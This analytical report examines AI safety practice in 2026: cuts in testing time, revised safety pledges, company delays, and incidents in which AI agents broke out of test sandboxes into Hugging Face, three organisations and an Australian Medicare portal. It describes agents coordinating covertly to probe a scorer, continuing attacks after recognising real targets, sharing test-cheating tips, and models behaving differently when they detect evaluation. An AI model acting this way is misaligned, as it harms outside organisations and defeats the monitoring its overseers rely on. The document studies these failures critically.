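There is much less direct evidence on AI. Kroll and colleagues point to the large internet platforms, which stay available almost all the time even though their software is complex and constantly changing. This is good evidence that software companies can adopt such discipline when they want to. But unlike a wrongly refused loan, an outage is obvious within minutes and costs the company revenue.

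Kasneci and Kasneci describe their proposals as illustrative and call for studies of whether the proposals help people detect and correct errors in practice. OpenAI's experience with its model for long tasks shows that limited use can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. But a single case like this doesn't show how many other failures went unnoticed or how much harm the pause in access prevented.

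Companies could run some of the missing experiments cheaply. The shop, for example, could randomly assign its clerks to see the agent's recommendation either along with the file or only after recording their own decision. It would plant 100 wrong recommendations in each group's cases. If the first group caught 60 and the second 80, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 8 to 32 percentage points, and the shop would have good reason to hide the recommendation until the clerk had decided.

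## Has competition cut safety work? Testing times, pledges and delays

Nobody can randomly assign rivals to frontier developers, so the evidence on whether competition has cut their safety work comes from what they have done while competing. If it has, we would expect them to have tested less as rivals caught up and dropped promises that would hold them back. We would also expect them to have been reluctant to delay models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both announced delays in 2026.

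### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One current tester thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less. OpenAI said that safety was still a priority, and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of nearly finished models.

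The reply about automated tools is partly convincing, because a program can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, which would take people weeks. But it can't run a test that nobody has written, and people need time with a model to notice odd behaviour. Tests of a nearly finished model also miss the effects of any later changes.

The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the cut in testing time. GPT-4 was a large advance, and a company that releases frequent smaller updates can't test each one for six months and may not need to. But competition is probably one reason updates are so frequent. Ten updates a year with a week of testing each would get ten weeks of testing in total, compared with 26 for GPT-4 alone.

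Outside testers made similar complaints in July 2026. Some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks before a release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap keeps them from finishing large evaluations in time. At the same number of trials per day, a tester who gets three days instead of fifteen can run only a fifth as many trials. By the rule of three, the lowest failure rate that an error-free test can rule out is then five times as high.

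Competition isn't the only possible cause. Larger tests need more computing power, which is expensive, and models score so highly on older tests that testers need harder ones. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that one harder hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames the short windows and limited access on companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. That gives testers a reason to complain less, although they would also benefit from more time and access.

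None of these testers named the companies that had cut their time, and the article includes no company's reply on that point. To check the complaints, an outsider would need to know when each tester got access, to which version of the model and with what limits. The tests that companies run themselves are even harder to count. The time before a public release may also be the wrong thing to measure. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model can cause harm during training or internal tests, so outside testing should start earlier.

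### Pledges that depend on rivals

Changes to written promises are easier to check. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on dangerous capabilities, in April 2025, days after the Financial Times report. Anthropic rewrote its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026.

| | Earlier promise | Revised version | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a model only if the risk that remains after safeguards is "medium" or lower | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The rival's release raises the danger anyway, so OpenAI's safeguards can prevent less of it |
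| Anthropic | Pause the training of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors | If careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace |

OpenAI's new provision required it to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

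OpenAI's reason has some merit, because its safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has released an unprotected model. Suppose the rival's model raises the annual chance of a serious AI-assisted attack from 1% to 5%. A second unprotected model might raise it only to 5.5%, because most people who want to misuse a model can already do so. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent half a percentage point of risk, rather than the four they would have prevented if the rival's model were protected. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The rival might also add safeguards later, which would leave OpenAI's model as the main danger.

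Anthropic's condition closely resembles a result from the race models, in which the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. Under the condition, Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, has defended companies that revise their promises. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compares the promises to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. Knowledge of AI risk is immature, and rigorous standards could take decades to develop. He would rather critics ask how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the open questions than complain that the early versions lack rigour.

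An earlier change at Anthropic fits this defence fairly well. In 2023, the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had kept only part of this promise when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. It had defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level, but not the detailed tests that would warn of them. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic may well have learned that its first plan was impractical, but Obsolete points out that the main list of policy changes didn't mention the dropped promise, which appeared only in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

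The revisions in the table are harder to defend as lessons about safety, because both make a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do. At most, Anthropic may have learned that no law or agreement would restrain its rivals. The revisions are the clearest evidence for the competition explanation, because the companies cite competition as the reason for them. But they only permit less safety work, and don't show that either company has done less.

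### Pressure to approve projects in ordinary companies

Banks and shops are rarely in a race like this, but their managers may still feel rushed. *Assessing AI deployment risks and security challenges* (Milburn, 2026) describes a survey by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, in which 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers said they had felt pressure to approve AI projects despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but went ahead because of competitive and internal demands. That is about 530 people if it means one in seven of everyone surveyed, or about 350 if it means one in seven of those who felt pressure.

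These people knew about the danger, so the survey supports the competition explanation better than the expertise explanation. But an internal demand could come from a chief executive's enthusiasm or a budget deadline, and the figures don't separate such demands from competition. Security staff probably feel pressure to approve ordinary software too, and the survey doesn't compare the two. TrendAI also sells products to companies with security concerns about AI, so it benefits from a high figure.

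In the same survey, 57% of respondents said AI was advancing faster than they could secure it. A manager who believes this may approve a project because other companies seem to be approving theirs, even if no company would gain much by being first.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI's delays followed incidents in which its agents got into outside systems. In August, it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In late September, it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had planned that release for October. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December, so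 the replacement came at most about two months after the planned release.

OpenAI's pauses show that it cared about more than speed. Its incidents had brought investigations and bad publicity, so the pauses may have protected its reputation as well as outsiders. They are some evidence for the opposing view, that fear of such consequences makes companies careful, although OpenAI paused after the harm had occurred.

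Anthropic's delay was different because no incident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wants time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend).

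Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior team leaders, to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The company had also paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, and limited its own staff's use of another model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

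Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks in 2025.

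However, the delay doesn't stop Anthropic from improving and selling the models it already has. The software blog Tech Trenches reports that in the meantime the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A late start to pretraining will affect customers only when the next model would have been ready.

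Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait will probably delay that research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 10% faster, a 14-day wait would set them back about 1.4 days. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and a first step.

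Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify any of this. No outsider saw the original November date or will see pretraining start, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, so Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work. The blog still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

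The objection is good, but Anthropic could answer it easily. CyberScoop reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could confirm the old and new dates and check which projects used a new model during its 14 days. They could also check whether the 100 employees changed jobs. That matters more than the dates, because a start date can slip for ordinary reasons such as a late delivery of chips.

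Tech Trenches also suggests that Anthropic tends to issue warnings about AI close to product launches and fundraising, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this. There were so many launches in 2026 that almost any announcement would have been close to one. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, so index funds had to buy it. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, though they evidently didn't see it as a serious loss.

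### What Anthropic told its investors

A company selling shares must disclose risks to its business. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that an earlier version called safety work "resource-intensive", with uncertain returns. New models drive the company's revenue, and Anthropic described continuous, overlapping releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

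Anthropic therefore expects the trade-off between safety and speed that most race models assume, but it did not estimate the delay in months or the expense in dollars. Prospectuses also list almost anything that could go wrong, partly as protection against lawsuits, and KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's. In the same prospectus, Anthropic says it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. It could be right about both the trade-off and the market if customers pay for a model that follows instructions but not for protection against a rare catastrophe.

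Safety research has to compete for computing power and experienced staff, which are scarcer than money. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Wang and Soni report that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in a sample week in July. Without figures for earlier years, outsiders cannot tell whether competition has reduced that share.

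Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to KSAT. The company is aware of this danger and partly controls the speed of development, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain why it continues. Mowshowitz's interpretation is that Anthropic believes it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to automate its own research.

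### Whether one company can slow down alone

Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down alone for several weeks, at least if it is ahead and has plenty of cash. In late October, Mowshowitz considered Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. No company has shown that it can keep slowing down while rivals overtake it, and Anthropic's revised policy suggests it wouldn't try. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but expects any general slowdown to cover the whole industry.

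One company's restraint might achieve more if others copy it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it can work through hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Something similar happened with outside evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them, made on the same day that Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations in.

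But admitting evaluators slows a company only a little. A delay slows it more, and a rival can't match a delay it can't observe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, companies can pace themselves only if each notices quickly when the other speeds up. thezvi also objects that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, so its strategy gives it a reason to stay ahead, which encourages everyone else to go faster.

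A common rule would avoid some of these problems, because a company that slowed down would know that its rivals had to as well. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed in September calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so it doesn't provide that assurance. Khanna (2026), a congressman, complains that it also has no penalties and no timeline.

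The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, are binding, but according to Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, both rely mainly on companies' self-assessments. A company under competitive pressure can choose an easy test and pass it. Illinois has tried to address this weakness with an audit law, though Congress could still override it.

Meanwhile, the federal government has restrained individual companies informally. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). A company can't count on such pressure to hold its rivals back, since it doesn't know whom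 the government will restrain next or for how long.

Amodei has proposed a federal law that would require all frontier developers to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then test the model, regulators could block training or release, and evaluators would work inside each company. CyberScoop reports that Amodei prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards to limiting computing power, because blocking would let a company move faster by making its models safer. Under the proposal, states could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

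The proposal also includes a longer version of the 14-day rule, with a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each new model made research 10% faster, the wait would delay progress by six to nine days per model, or more if it outlasted the time between models. That delay seems tolerable, given that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months. The delay would be much longer if a model could do most of the research itself, and the rule is meant to slow that kind of progress.

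Anthropic has lobbied for looser rules than those in Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic employee soon said the company would change that part. The blog adds that a company with Anthropic's money can afford mandatory tests and long waits more easily than a smaller developer trying to catch up. Such a law could therefore slow the race partly by reducing the number of competitors.

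## Is expertise enough? The 2026 failures at leading AI companies

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Frontier developers like these employ many of the people who understand AI models, and laws that require testing and outside review depend on such people. If a lack of expertise were the main reason organisations fail to deploy AI safely, these companies should rarely make basic mistakes.

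The models did this during tests and training, not while working for customers. The incidents are still relevant to the expertise explanation, because a developer running an agent on a real network must, like a deployer, limit what the agent can reach and notice when it exceeds those limits.

Three of the cases are well documented. The dates below come from the companies' own accounts and, for the Medicare case, also from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November.

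| Case | Agents got in | Developer noticed | Developer told those affected | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |

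### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards used in its customers' versions so that they wouldn't hide what the models could do. Instead it relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. The agents could still reach one internal service, which supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in that service, then used leaked login details and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

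The plan assumed that the sandbox would contain the models, even though OpenAI was still trying to measure how well they could break into software. Its engineers had tested the sandbox, but they couldn't test for flaws that nobody had found yet.

The agents also had a reason to look for a workaround. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which are probably impossible. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find details of the automatic scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained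 each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. The leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

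OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its detection of this kind of behaviour since studying the incident. An alert also helps only if someone stops the test in response, and nobody did after the alert on 27 June.

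Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not connect its own models to the attack until 20 July, when it was investigating an alert about its systems.

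OpenAI has since restricted internet access from its research systems and added independent layers of isolation. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the default on 27 June would have been to pause the test. Instead, the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

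### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

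A contractor called Irregular had supplied the test environment. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access.

Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have caught this by properly checking the connections before the tests or by monitoring the logs during them. A network engineer who knew nothing about AI might have found the problem by trying to load an outside website from one of the machines.

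Reading a sample of the records afterwards would probably not have been enough. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 runs.

The three models behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
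- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public site, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was a simulation.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

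Anthropic regards the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. This description fits the third case best. In the first case, the false instructions explain why the model began the attack but not why it continued after identifying the system as real. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior", regardless of what it had concluded about its surroundings.

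Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised to monitor test records continuously and check its contractors more rigorously. It also suggests that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits might have prevented the problem. Such instructions would be easy to write, but an agent may not follow them, as when Replit's agent ignored a written limit.

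### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Nobody had asked it to hack anything. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

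OpenAI seems to have assumed that an agent with an innocent research question would stick to public sources. It had no live check to stop the agent if it went beyond them. The company found the breach about eight weeks later, when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

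OpenAI took at least another 29 days to send that email. It went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach.

Jason Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first and because its staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation", as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Wanting the facts is reasonable when an early warning might be wrong, but for those 29 days OpenAI knew about a hole in a government website that the government couldn't close because it didn't know about it.

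OpenAI now notifies affected organisations even when its information is incomplete, and monitors models in real time during training. By early October, it had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. The new procedures evidently make notification faster, but this case is no evidence that they prevent intrusions. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

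### Several developers, one contractor

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by Irregular. KTVU reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave the model internet access. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in one of its own tests with Irregular. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one.

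Google's case also came from a test of hacking ability, though KTVU doesn't name a contractor. In May, a Gemini model got into three companies' systems by guessing passwords or finding them in public. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

The Irregular cases at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI shouldn't count as three separate failures, because they involved the same supplier and the same kind of fault. In both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, a name meant to be fictional belonged to somebody real, and they may have used the same test. A mistake in one supplier's environment can affect every developer that uses it, however good the developer's own staff are.

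Using an expert contractor can also weaken the checks. Each developer could reasonably expect a security company to know whether its own machines were online, and Irregular could expect its customers to say what they needed. The bank that buys a loan agent is in a similar position when it assumes the software firm has tested the product.

One advantage of sharing a supplier is that a discovery by one customer can help the others. Anthropic told Irregular about its cases on 27 July, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed theirs nine days later. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

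### Which explanation fits

A lack of knowledge about AI explains little of these failures. OpenAI had spent about a decade studying reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. It also had monitors that could detect the behaviour, and a team had seen some of it in May. But that knowledge didn't reach the people who decided whether to restart the tests. Anthropic's staff may have underestimated how far a model would go if they told it that everything was simulated. That would be a gap in knowledge about AI, but it would have mattered much less if the machines had been offline.

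Poor security and operating practice fits all three cases better. Somebody should have checked the connection, monitored the tests, passed on the early warnings and known whom to call at a government agency. Companies that don't use AI do these things too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes that weak escalation contributed to the incident.

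The evidence of haste is circumstantial. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that somebody had taken control of the package service, which looks rushed, but its engineers may have thought they had fixed the problem. Anthropic's open connection could have resulted from an ordinary misunderstanding between two companies that were not in a hurry. The delay in telling Australia was more a matter of slowness than of haste.

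How quickly OpenAI found more resources for safety afterwards is a better clue to the effect of competition. Jason Kwon told the inquiry in October that the share of computing power OpenAI uses to improve alignment had "substantially increased", to a "low double-digit percentage". OpenAI made this change within three months, so it probably already had the computing power and was using it for other work. It may have put speed first, or it may not have realised that it needed the extra safety work until its agents attacked someone.

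OpenAI also attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. In April, few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would divide up work and attack another company. One of the three independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot. By 7 July, however, OpenAI's staff could have recognised that the tests were unsafe to restart, even without predicting the attack, because they had already seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and take over a shared service.

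Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's first announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" in a post quoted by The National (2026). She complained that talk of "rogue" models draws attention away from what OpenAI did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The two views are compatible, since a company can be careless without meaning harm. Gebru is right that "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that nobody could have stopped the agents.

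The independent review can't establish how careless OpenAI was. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and saw about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the events were presented but still published embarrassing facts. On 28 July, the day before it agreed the terms of this review, METR had called for broader independent investigations that would also cover root causes. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, and could take weeks or months.

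The three cases show that knowing a great deal about AI doesn't guarantee safe operation, though not that such knowledge is useless. Frontier developers run far more dangerous tests than a bank does, so they could have more serious accidents even if they were better at preventing them. Expertise also helped afterwards, since an organisation that couldn't search 141,006 records of AI behaviour would never have found Anthropic's six.

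### What companies publish and what they don't

The published failures are a selected sample, because an incident becomes public only if somebody discovers it and then discloses it or tells a journalist. The affected organisations often don't discover it, as the Anthropic and Medicare cases show. Which failures become public therefore depends largely on whether the developer looks for them and what it does with the results.

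In September, Fortune (2026) described another case, in which OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI discussed it publicly only after a Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company admitted that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. This is partly reasonable, because models often misbehave in small ways during training and nobody would read a report on every instance, but the lack of a standard also lets a company choose which failures to mention.

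Companies that disclose more intrusions look less safe. Suppose two developers have each had 20 intrusions. The first searches all its records, finds 18 and publishes them all. The second searches a tenth of its records, finds two and publishes one. The first appears 18 times as dangerous, although the only difference is that it investigated more thoroughly and published everything it found.

The real totals are hard to compare because the companies' searches differed in scope. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, whereas Anthropic's July review found three affected organisations. OpenAI's models may have misbehaved more often, but its search also covered billions of test and training runs, while Anthropic's July review covered only cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds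 of millions of records for breaches of the country's government websites and found none, which is better evidence that none occurred than a lack of reports from a company that hasn't looked.

After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Meta's and Google's later disclosures strengthen the case for a pattern, but less than independent discoveries would. One involved a contractor already known to have had the problem, and the other followed a newspaper's inquiry. Nobody can calculate from these cases how often AI agents break into other people's systems.

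Criticism can also discourage disclosure. METR's investigators write that they knew their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after an incident. They say this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Similarly, staff who fear blame keep quiet about near misses.

The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. If every developer had to report, careful companies would no longer look worse just for being open. But the rule would also have to require developers to search their records, because they can't report incidents they haven't found. OpenAI said its own review of about 50 petabytes of data cost more than $500,000 a day, and a smaller developer would probably have to search less.

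## Can engineering methods cover systems that nobody fully understands?

Ordinary precautions, such as checking a network connection or pausing a test after an alert, would probably have prevented most of the 2026 break-ins. It is less clear that they would be enough for much more capable models. Some people expect careful companies to make the risk very small, while others think that engineering methods depend on conditions that trained models don't meet.

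### Amodei's argument and its critics

In the second of his essays on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei says he thinks the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well its staff can examine its inner workings, and whether they will withhold it when something looks wrong. He adds that AI is likely to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

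In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expected that time to bring greater "operational excellence" and progress in testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

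Zvi Mowshowitz, who named this position the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", thinks Amodei has to hold it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices. That is a reason to examine the position carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* makes a more substantial objection, that good operations are enough only if Anthropic's methods can solve the problems. Similarly, a hospital that gives every dose correctly can still lose a patient if no known drug treats the disease.

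Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei mainly about time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more capable than people. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so he expects an international agreement would be needed. His group's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

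### What engineers usually have to work with

Trained models only partly meet the conditions that bridge engineers rely on. A bridge designer starts with a specification, such as the load the bridge must carry, and uses steel whose strength the supplier has measured. If a bridge fails, other engineers can study the wreck and change the next design.

A deployer can often write a precise specification for the system around the model, as the shop did for its refunds, but nobody has a comparable specification for the general good behaviour that developers want from a frontier model. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how Claude should behave, but testers can only look for violations of it and can't list every situation in which Claude should comply with it.

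Even the limits on dangerous capabilities are partly a matter of judgement. In one test of biological risk, graders estimated that teams using Claude Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that its results did not cross the next risk threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody knows what number would have crossed it. A real engineering specification would set that number before the test.

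The behaviour of the parts is also uncertain. Training adjusts a model's numbers until its outputs improve, and the developer then has to find out how the resulting model behaves. Amodei writes in an essay on interpretability that people regarded models as inscrutable "black boxes" for decades, though he thinks recent research has begun to change this.

People can use something safely without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971, relying on the effects they had seen in a great many patients. A company could rely on an opaque model in the same way if the model behaved in tests as it does in use. But unlike aspirin, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

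### Evaluation awareness

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied it in six models at OpenAI. They compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

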